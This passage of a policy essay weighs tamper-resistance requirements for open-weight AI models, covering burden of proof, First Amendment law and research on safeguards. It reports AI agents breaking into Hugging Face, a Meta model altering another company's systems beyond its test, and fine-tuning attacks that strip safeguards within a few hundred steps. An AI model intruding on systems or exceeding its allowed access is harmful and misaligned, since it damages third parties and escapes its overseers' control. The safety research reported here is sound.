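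Competition came near the top of their list. A business that can download a model doesn't have to pay a frontier developer's prices or depend on a single supplier. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Masnick expects some open-weight model to become basic infrastructure, as Linux did for the internet, and thinks American restrictions would ensure that it came from outside the United States.

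However, the letter also advised organisations to reserve frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use efficient, specialised ones everywhere else. If that is good advice, most of the economic benefit comes from models that a well-drawn requirement wouldn't cover, though a fixed threshold would eventually cover the efficient models too.

A similar argument applies to privacy. Iaso runs a version of Qwen 3.6 at home to summarise chat messages, and estimates that 80 percent of the use of self-hosted models involves private data that people don't want to risk leaking. Iaso gave no source for the figure, but Mishcon de Reya also lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the professional uses of open models. Brooks pointed out that customers who run a model themselves don't have to rely on a hosting company's promise not to look at their data. Still, Iaso's model has 35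 billion parameters, an eightieth as many as Kimi K3. A rule aimed at the most capable models wouldn't stop Iaso from using it, though it might prevent Iaso from getting a much better one.

Safety researchers would lose access to the weights of new models, which would be hard to replace. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, set out the arguments on both sides in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It warned that restrictions could slow work on safety, bias and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), though it expected targeted restrictions to do less harm than broad ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify open models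 more freely than closed ones. Researchers could still use older models, which are enough for many experiments. But to find out whether the newest models hide their abilities, they have to study those models, and without published weights they could do so only on the developer's terms.

The advocates' most persuasive evidence is a security incident. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The company sent more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack to leading hosted models for analysis, but the models blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials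 in the logs outside the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that the hosted models that blocked the requests were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that the attackers were OpenAI's models.

So keeping weights closed didn't prevent this attack, and an open-weight model helped with the cleanup. Exempting less capable models from the requirement wouldn't fully solve this problem, because defenders want a model about as capable as the attacker's. Hosting companies could solve part of it by verifying security teams in advance and lifting the restrictions for them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. One incident can't show whether publishing the weights of more powerful models would help defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it would, especially in biology.

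The most general harm is concentration of power. Brooks called it "digital feudalism", an economy in which everyone has to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. Governments can also use this dependence to cut off access. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, by Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, mentions the action as one sign of Washington's new eagerness to regulate AI. If the weights had been open, nobody could have cut off users abroad who already had them on their own computers.

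But lifting every restriction would not guarantee this benefit. Brooks conceded that few companies may be able to afford frontier models, and that those with other profitable businesses may give the weights away only temporarily.

### How much evidence a ban should need

These losses are fairly certain, while the catastrophes a requirement is meant to prevent are not. Brooks based his case against precaution on this difference. He thought a regulator should consider how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how much confidence anyone can have in those estimates. He wanted open release permitted by default, with restrictions only where the risk is unacceptable and nothing less burdensome would reduce it. He pointed out that society has other defences, such as controls on the materials needed to make weapons.

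Brooks relied partly on the evidence available in August 2025, when he thought even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". At least for hacking, that judgement now looks wrong. In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents carried out a long intrusion against a real company. The agents ran on closed models, so the attack is little evidence that openness itself is dangerous, but an open model with the same abilities would pose the same danger and have no owner who could shut it down. Brooks's method still applies, but its answer for hacking is less reassuring than when he wrote.

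Brooks was also less opposed to regulation than Iaso. He objected to a pass mark for tamper resistance, but if necessary he would accept a duty on frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and document why they decided to publish. A developer could then publish a model that did badly in a tampering test, as long as it had considered the result.

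### Who gains from a restriction

Many advocates doubt the motives of the companies that warn about open weights. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In November, Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) raised the same suspicion in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observing that the big American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models reduced their commercial lead.

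Masnick made this charge against Anthropic in particular. In his paraphrase, the company opposes a ban on open models but wants to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible", by which he meant mainly distillation. He argued that if the government tests models for dangerous abilities, it will find them however the model acquired them, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hinders cheaper rivals. Lambert argued similarly in Interconnects that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve, so Anthropic was "effectively asking for" a wholesale ban on Chinese open models.

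Amodei's stated reason for proposing the crackdown was to stop China's government from catching up with American AI, and a safety test wouldn't do that. Masnick's argument would be decisive if the aim had been to prevent misuse by individuals, but Amodei's aim was different, whether or not it was a good one. Neither Masnick nor Lambert was discussing tamper resistance. Only Masnick's warning about costly box-checking is relevant to it, and he accepted that there are legitimate reasons for testing.

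Supporters of open-weight models have financial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia sells chips and benefits from every additional model that needs them, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the letter's first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), a paper on how companies use safety work to resist oversight, lists open-sourcing among the techniques that can steer regulators towards voluntary standards.

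Commercial interest doesn't predict every company's position. OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they mostly sell closed models. Masnick recounts that attention had turned to their absence, which may be why they signed. Knowing who profits also doesn't help determine whether a stranger can strip a model's safeguards for a few dollars, which requires experiments. The conflict of interest does justify keeping closed developers from writing the test or choosing the pass mark, since a small change to either could remove their competitors from the market.

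### Calling a ban a ban

If a bill openly prohibits the release of powerful open-weight models, legislators will hear from the hospitals, researchers and security teams that use them. A bill that requires "durable safeguards" may pass without their objections, because it sounds as though developers only need to take more care. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, which responded to the possible restrictions of July 2026, accepted that some caution was sensible but asked policymakers to be clear first about what people would lose if the technology were closed off.

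Some supporters openly propose a ban. MacCarthy argued in Tech Policy Press that mandatory reviews need one to have "any teeth". If the rule were challenged under the First Amendment, a judge would probably look at what it prevents people from publishing rather than at what its sponsors call it. Some commenters told the NTIA that the amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held that it protects open-source software, but the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has denied that there is any such general right.

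None of the replies to the advocates weakens this demand for openness. Even a narrow, temporary ban with disinterested sponsors has drawbacks, and a legislature should know them before it votes. It could begin by asking the sponsors to name one model above the threshold that would pass today. If they can't, they are proposing a moratorium, which may be justified, but they should then say how long they expect it to last and what defenders and researchers should use in the meantime.

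## The case that developers should carry the burden of proof

A supporter of a tamper-resistance requirement can admit that no model would pass it today and still defend it. When the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the decision has to go against someone. Supporters think it should be the developer, because the developer understands the model best, it chooses to release weights it can't take back, and the people it puts at risk never agreed to the risk.

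### Why the developer should have to show safety

A company that wrongly keeps a model private can publish it later, but it can't take back a model it has already published. *Beyond the Binary* says open models have "no undo button". Supporters conclude that when nobody knows whether a release is safe, the law should err on the side of keeping the model private.

But withholding a model can also do lasting damage. If a security team needs a model in July to analyse an attack, getting it in December is no use. A model also loses value as better ones appear, so a year's delay may eliminate most of the benefit. The danger from a model can also fade as defenders repair the software flaws it can find, but instructions for growing a virus stay dangerous for much longer.

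The developer chose the training data and ran the internal tests, so it starts out knowing more about the model than a regulator does. If the regulator has to prove danger, the developer has a reason not to look for any, because whatever it finds could block the release. Requiring the developer to prove safety would force it to run tests. It may pick tests it expects to pass, so outsiders would need to check them.

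*Beyond the Binary* gives an example of what happens when each developer decides for itself. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek released its May update of the open-weight R1 with minimal constraints, though it outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, as the report acknowledges, so R1 may have been the less dangerous model, but outsiders had little evidence to judge whether it was.

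The developer also doesn't bear most of the harm. If somebody uses the model to start an epidemic, the victims will mostly be strangers, and the damage could far exceed anything the company could pay. But most of the benefits go to strangers too. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A developer that gives a model away earns only a small part of what it is worth to hospitals and researchers. If the developer must also pay for an expensive proof of safety, it may withhold a model that would make everyone better off. Public money for testing would reduce that problem while leaving the burden of proof on the developer.

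Closed models also endanger third parties. The July 2026 open letter, in the copy Microsoft hosts, notes that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". So harm to third parties can't justify placing the burden of proof on open developers alone, and MacCarthy and Amodei both accept this.

### If no model passes

When no model passes a tamper-resistance test, supporters of the requirement infer that something is wrong with the models, not with the test as critics claim. Mowshowitz made this argument when he defended SB 1047. Similarly, if no available bridge design can carry a train, engineers don't understate the train's weight.

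*Beyond the Binary* asks whether some models will eventually become too capable for any tier in which open release is safe, leaving most of the world without access to them. It calls this "a natural consequence of a robust risk mitigation policy". But it says many existing models may count as low-risk under a credible standard, and for release it requires credible evidence, not proof, that a developer can effectively mitigate the risks.

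The bridge comparison works when auditors strip a model's safeguards and the model then gives real help with a virus. That failure is evidence about the model, and relaxing the rule wouldn't make the model safer. The comparison works less well when auditors attack the model for a month and find nothing, but the model still fails because nobody can prove that a better attack doesn't exist. That result reflects the limits of testing more than it reflects the model. A legislature that relies on the supporters' argument therefore needs a test that a safe model could pass.

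Supporters also answer the complaint that the catastrophes are hypothetical. *Beyond the Binary* concedes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns that without advance testing, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

### MacCarthy on removable safeguards

Some people think reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless, since a criminal can remove them afterwards. MacCarthy describes how an open-weight Chinese model without guardrails answered when Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, told it he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus.

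MacCarthy still thinks developers should have to install safeguards and submit them for review. He doesn't think the possibility of removal justifies leaving them out, and he notes that people can also defeat the safety features of closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. He regards publishing the weights as a separate business decision that shouldn't release a company from duties it would otherwise have.

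MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, an outside testing company's configuration mistake gave the model access to the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to exempt the new version from the testing the old one needed just because anyone will be able to download it.

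The example is persuasive because nobody removed safeguards in the incident. Most businesses that download Muse Spark 1.2 won't want to remove them, and they need a model that won't break into other people's computers. Removable safeguards help prevent accidents like this one, but they do little to stop someone who wants to make a virus.

MacCarthy's comparison with closed models is weaker. Customers normally fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers, so the developer can inspect the training data, test the result and close the account. Distilling a closed model takes much more work than removing the refusals from an open model's weights.

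So he makes a good case for reviewing open models, but not for requiring safeguards that survive tampering. His argument even counts against a strict requirement, because a rule that failed every model with removable safeguards would give no credit for those safeguards, which he considers worth having. He wants to ban models that fail their reviews, but he doesn't specify what should count as failing.

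### What Amodei asked for in July 2026

In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei says the greater of his two fears is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression of its own people. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the models have open weights, and notes that the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army.

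His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may increase these risks because the developer loses control of the model. But he sees no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

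Amodei therefore wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, not a ban on open-weight models as a category. He thought testing should determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, and that neither question should "be decided in advance".

Amodei's proposal demands less than a tamper-resistance requirement. A model whose safeguards come off in minutes could still pass if testers found it wasn't dangerous without them. He didn't ask developers to show that safeguards last, and he didn't specify what test result would keep the weights private. However, his worry that safeguards are hard to apply to open models supports a stricter test than he requested, one in which testers remove the safeguards first.

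Amodei also disagreed with the signatories of the open letter about who benefits from openness. They wrote that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, because many teams can find and fix a model's faults. He thought it at least as likely that open access would help attackers more. He wrote that a sufficiently capable model might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines.

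Amodei wanted testing to settle this dispute too, but it can probably settle only half of it. Testers can give a model to volunteers and see whether it helps them plan an attack, but before release they can't easily measure how much it would help thousands of defenders over the following years. Some uncertainty will remain after any realistic amount of testing, and Amodei doesn't say in his statement who should lose in that case.

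### A worked example of the burden

A hypothetical example shows when the burden of proof decides the outcome. Suppose publishing a model would bring a benefit worth 10 units and might cause a catastrophe with a harm of 1,000 units. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected harm is 10 units, equal to the benefit, so release is worthwhile only if the chance is below 1 percent.

Now suppose that, after all the tests, the chance could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent. The expected harm could then be as low as 1, which would make the release well worth it, or as high as 50, which would make it a terrible idea. The evidence can't show whether the chance is above or below 1 percent. If the developer has to show that it is below, the weights stay private, and if the regulator has to show that it is above, the developer publishes them.

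| Chance of catastrophe that the evidence allows (invented) | Outcome if the developer carries the burden | Outcome if the regulator carries it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 percent | release | release |
| 0.1 to 5 percent | no release | release |
| 2 to 5 percent | no release | no release |

Better tests would narrow the range, so the burden of proof would decide fewer cases. If a rival had already published a similar model, the extra harm from a new release might be 100 units instead of 1,000. Release would then be worthwhile unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 10 percent, and every model in the table could be released regardless of who carried the burden.

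A legislature also has to decide how strong the proof must be. Suppose experts think it 60 percent likely that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, and 40 percent likely that it is 5 percent. The release is probably worthwhile, but the average chance of catastrophe is about 2.1 percent, so the expected harm is about 21, twice the benefit. A regulator that had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil courts, would lose, and the developer would go ahead with a release that was a bad bet for everyone else.

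Because publication is irreversible, waiting can be better even when publishing immediately would be worthwhile. Suppose a model looks safer, with experts 90 percent confident that the chance of harm is 0.1 percent and 10 percent confident that it is 5 percent. The expected harm is 5.9, so publishing now yields a net gain of 4.1. Suppose instead that the developer waits a year, which reduces the benefit from 10 to 8, and that research in the meantime shows which figure is right. The developer then publishes only if the chance is 0.1 percent, and the expected gain is 6.3.

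That depends on the research succeeding. If the developer waits a year, learns nothing and publishes anyway, the expected gain falls to 2.1. The irreversibility argument is therefore much stronger for a delay that will produce evidence than for an indefinite one. A legislature that puts the burden of proof on developers should also fund the research that would let them meet it.

### Medicines, aircraft and harder pills

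Supporters can point to other industries where the applicant must show that a product is safe. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes a licensing system for AI modelled on several of them. The US Food and Drug Administration takes a new medicine through laboratory research, trials on people and official review, and monitors it after it goes on sale. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must meet the requirements for both a construction permit and an operating licence.

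People don't generally call drug regulation a ban on drugs, because companies regularly get medicines approved. This is partly because the regulator accepts some harm. Chemotherapy makes patients very ill, but the FDA approves it because cancer is worse. Companies also have established ways to run drug trials and know roughly what kind of result they need. A tamper-resistance requirement without an agreed test or an acceptable level of risk would lack the features that let companies get medicines approved.

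The FDA can withdraw a medicine that turns out to be dangerous, and aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. An airline also needs approval to make a major change to an approved design. Regulators can't do any of this once a model's weights are published, so supporters have good reason to want more evidence before release than the FDA and aviation authorities demand.

Drug and aircraft approval is also mostly about ordinary use. A drug company has to show that its medicine helps patients who take it as directed, but it doesn't have to show that nobody could use it to poison someone.

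Opioid painkillers are a partial exception. In 2010 Purdue Pharma began selling a version of OxyContin that was harder to crush and inject. In 2013 the FDA refused to approve generic copies of the older pill. That was a kind of tamper-resistance requirement, but a manufacturer could meet it because a harder pill already existed and nobody demanded that it stop everyone who tried to tamper with it. The decision also kept cheaper rivals to Purdue's product off the market, so the suspicion that companies profit from safety rules also arises outside AI.

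The software developer Dries Buytaert compares AI models to cars. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, he points out that manufacturers certify their vehicles to government standards, drivers need licences, and a bar may be liable for serving a drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. Buytaert thinks governments should rarely block a model's release, but his principle still leaves the developer responsible for the decision to publish, which is the only one it controls.

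### When the government must prove its case

American law on speech starts from the opposite presumption. A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court described preventing such restraints as the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of a free press. If publishing weights is speech, a law that makes developers prove their case before they publish would be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

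In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Courts have developed two sets of rules that could provide those protections, one for outright bans and one for licences.

The government must meet an extremely high standard to prohibit publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let it stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. As Mark and Scher recount, the government must show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Supporters of a tamper-resistance requirement can show that damage from a release would be irreparable, but not that it would surely happen, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would fall far short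 of that standard.

In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. He reasoned that the First Amendment couldn't protect information destructive enough to end free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent allows such a restraint for a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

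A licensing system faces an easier test. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court required safeguards for applicants. Mark and Scher list four conditions from this line of cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last condition reverses the supporters' rule. In the invented example, placing the burden on the government would let the developer publish a model whose chance of catastrophe might be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent.

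The courts haven't always required the government to carry that burden. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices thought the city needn't carry it, because a business that depends on a licence has enough reason to go to court itself. A large AI company is more like such a business than like a cinema with one film to show. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards for permits that regulate only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content.

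### Whether weights are speech

This matters only if the First Amendment covers weights, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers even ordinary software. The lower courts first addressed software in cases about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but US export rules required a licence and the State Department refused him one. A federal appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code, the form in which people write software, to explain ideas to one another. The court expressly left object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, out of its ruling.

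Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, warns against reading much into that victory. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then settled, so the opinion has no legal force. But other courts adopted its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third held that it also protects a program for unlocking DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing the program because the order targeted what the program did rather than any message it carried.

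Rozenshtein thinks weights resemble object code. A programmer can understand a few lines of source code, but even an expert can't read a model's billions of weights, which serve mainly as instructions to a machine. He also rejects the idea that an object becomes speech because people can learn from it. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, he notes that giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that this doesn't turn padlocks into speech. Mark and Scher likewise think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the weights.

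Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Players have a right to a video game, so a government can't ban it on the ground that its object code isn't speech. Users might have a similar right to a language model, but he doubts that this would give them a right to the weights, since most people can use a hosted model. That reasoning is weaker for a hospital that can't send its records to another company.

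Others think the First Amendment covers much more. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech", because their makers build them out of human expression to model human expression. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on the public's right to receive information and on a developer's right to editorial control, which he thinks protects a company's choices about training data and guardrails. If he is right, a tamper-resistance requirement would raise a constitutional problem even if weights weren't speech, since it would pressure companies to filter their data and design their guardrails in particular ways. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle position that a model's outputs are not well described as messages from one human to another, but that weights and outputs may still have some First Amendment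 protection.

The most recent appeals court ruling on the general question concerns guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing untraceable plastic pistols. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who aren't registered or licensed as gun manufacturers, and the company sued. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against it. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company hadn't given enough facts to show which kind its files were.

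Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection because it confirmed that code can be speech. An AI developer could try to use this by pointing to researchers who study weights to learn how models work. Rozenshtein would answer that research is a minor use and that people mostly download weights to run them. The ruling doesn't settle who would carry the burden of proof in a licensing system, because the trial court never reached the question of prior restraint.

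Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The company says the appeals courts disagree on the question. In September the Court told New Jersey's attorney general to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), but that doesn't mean it will take the case. Even a ruling for the company might not help AI developers much, because an engineer can understand a pistol design by looking at it but can't understand a model's weights that way.

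If courts do treat weights as speech, a tamper-resistance requirement could still survive. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the restriction doesn't depend on content, the government needs only an important interest and a looser fit. Mark and Scher think the stricter standard might apply, because a test for whether a tampered model gives instructions for a biological weapon depends on what the model writes. They are encouraged by *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack anyone. But that law concerned help to named organisations, whereas a developer publishes weights to the whole world. Thorlin (2026), in *The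 Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more pessimistic, and thinks the Court's decisions leave the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

A legislature could avoid much of the legal risk by dividing the burden of proof. Before releasing the weights, the developer would have to attack its own safeguards, hand over the results and let outsiders repeat the tests. The government would then have to justify any refusal in court. Mark and Scher seem to need some such division, because they want developers to demonstrate safety but also list the government's burden among the safeguards for licensing. Supporters could keep their best practical argument, that the company with the knowledge should produce the evidence. But they would have to give up the rule that weights stay private when safety is uncertain, and tests of the most capable models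 may usually be inconclusive.

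## Whether any safeguard now survives determined fine-tuning

The argument that the requirement is a ban depends on the premise that no method gives an open-weight model safeguards that survive determined fine-tuning. Whether a safeguard survives an attacker with a limited budget depends a lot on when the developer builds it in. If the developer adds protections to a finished model, researchers can usually undo them within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model during training has held up much longer in some experiments, but nearly all of them used models far smaller than the ones a requirement would cover.

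### Safeguards added after training

Training a model to refuse questions leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. A tamperer only has to get the model to answer again, which takes very little data.

Fine-tuning tends to restore unlearned knowledge almost as quickly, even though unlearning is supposed to go deeper. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that tools applied after training persistently struggle to change a model's internal knowledge deeply enough to prevent this.

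TAR, a prominent 2024 attempt to improve tamper resistance, simulated tampering during safety training so that the model would learn to stay safe through it. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparisons because it was expensive and delicate to run. They cite two later re-evaluations, which found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable.

TAR's history is fairly typical. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best results that outside testers have confirmed run to several hundred. Teams also use different attacks and measures, so their claims are hard to compare. *TamperBench* is an attempt to run the same tests on all the defences.

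Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model with published defences built in. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each, two of which were harmless fine-tuning of the sort a hospital might do. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. An automated grader scored answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to compliant, specific and convincing answers. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that has lost most of its knowledge isn't much of a threat even if it answers every request.

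All 21 models failed, with at least one attack on each producing a harmfulness score above 0.74. One of them, a Mistral model, scored 0.64 before any tampering. The worst score for the TAR version of Llama was 0.12 lower than for the undefended version. But even before tampering, the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, against about 0.45 for the undefended model, so some of its apparent safety may just reflect lower general ability.

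The team then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models with 8 billion parameters. None withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2 percent harmful. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This is useful for preventing accidents or stopping people who don't try very hard.

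Making the model larger didn't help either. In preliminary tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model presumably gives better answers once it stops refusing.

TamperBench covers refusals, so it doesn't show whether unlearning does better. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested nine earlier defences, including several unlearning methods, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted the fine-tuning steps needed for the model to score above 60 percent on weapons-related biology questions. In one setting, the nine protected versions took between 20 and 66 steps, with TAR lasting the longest. A Llama model without any of these defences took 10, so the defences added at most 56 steps, which is very little protection.

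### Leaving the knowledge out

With data filtering, a tamperer has to teach the model the missing subject, which ought to take much longer than undoing refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in what the team had removed from that text. To find dangerous material, the team compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. This flagged about 8 percent of the documents. In the strictest version, the team removed all of these, including plenty of harmless biology. In a milder version, for the last part of training, they used a small classifier to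 identify the harmless documents among those flagged and kept them. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

The standard test of what models know about biological threats, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that someone working on a biological weapon would probably also know. But a model can get 46 percent right by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for guessing at random among the four options. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

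The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text on these subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted, which was more than ten times better than the defences added after training had managed. (This is presumably where the UK AI Security Institute got the similar figure in its own advice on open-weight models.)

Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered ones gained no knowledge of biological threats. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful text. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model to write letters would therefore be much less likely to give it dangerous knowledge by accident than if it had used a model protected by circuit breaking.

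The main weakness of filtering is that a model will still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it. The team had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the tested models each question along with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well because they could still understand the kind of material that had been filtered out of their training data. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped this, but none of the defences withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together.

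O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could have read it without the model. This is reassuring when the passage simply states the answer, but less reassuring when it is a long technical paper that a novice can't follow, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult papers.

Filtering also seems to work for dangerous knowledge but not for harmful behavior. Other researchers who filtered toxic and broadly harmful text out of the training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because scientific facts are precise and appear in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a bad request. A filtered model might therefore lack the knowledge needed to grow a virus but still comply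 when someone asks for help growing one.

The researchers also tried training the filtered models on deliberately false biology, but it didn't work. The false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because training on anything that resembled biology made them better at guessing.

### Separating and suppressing knowledge during training

Filtering removes virology knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. To give them a fuller version, a developer would have to train a second model, and training a leading model is extremely expensive.

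*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this called GRAM. It came out of the collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei mentioned as a possible route to safer open weights. The developer adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology, the text always updates the virology module but updates the main part of the model only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can then delete the module, leaving a model close to one that never trained on the virology papers.

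The team tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters, using it to isolate virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They measured how well each version predicted text on a subject and compared it with a model trained on everything. A score of 0.5 meant the version did as well as the full model had halfway through its training. By this measure, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. One GRAM training run also produced versions that would have taken five separate runs with filtering.

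GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. Developers can't expect to identify every dangerous document among billions, so the team removed the labels from half the training data. The filtered models were then trained on a lot of text that should have been removed, and scored 0.85 on the subjects the filter was meant to exclude, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM's modules had apparently absorbed much of the unlabelled text on their subjects. For a developer that publishes only one version of its model, this advantage may matter more than the savings on training.

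When the team tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning. But they used only about half a million tokens for each subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what was used on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. They call this a limited adversary and expect a better-equipped one to recover at least part of the knowledge. They also haven't tested the effect of training a GRAM model to follow instructions, which nearly every developer does before release. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Roland and colleagues called the research preliminary and said Anthropic hadn't applied it to its production models.

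In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering, which still lets a model learn what it can about the forbidden subject from the remaining text. DETER also trains the model against forbidden documents. Each ordinary training step adjusts the weights to make the next word in a document more likely. After every 50 such steps, from the beginning of training to the end, DETER adds one that makes the words of a forbidden document *less* likely.

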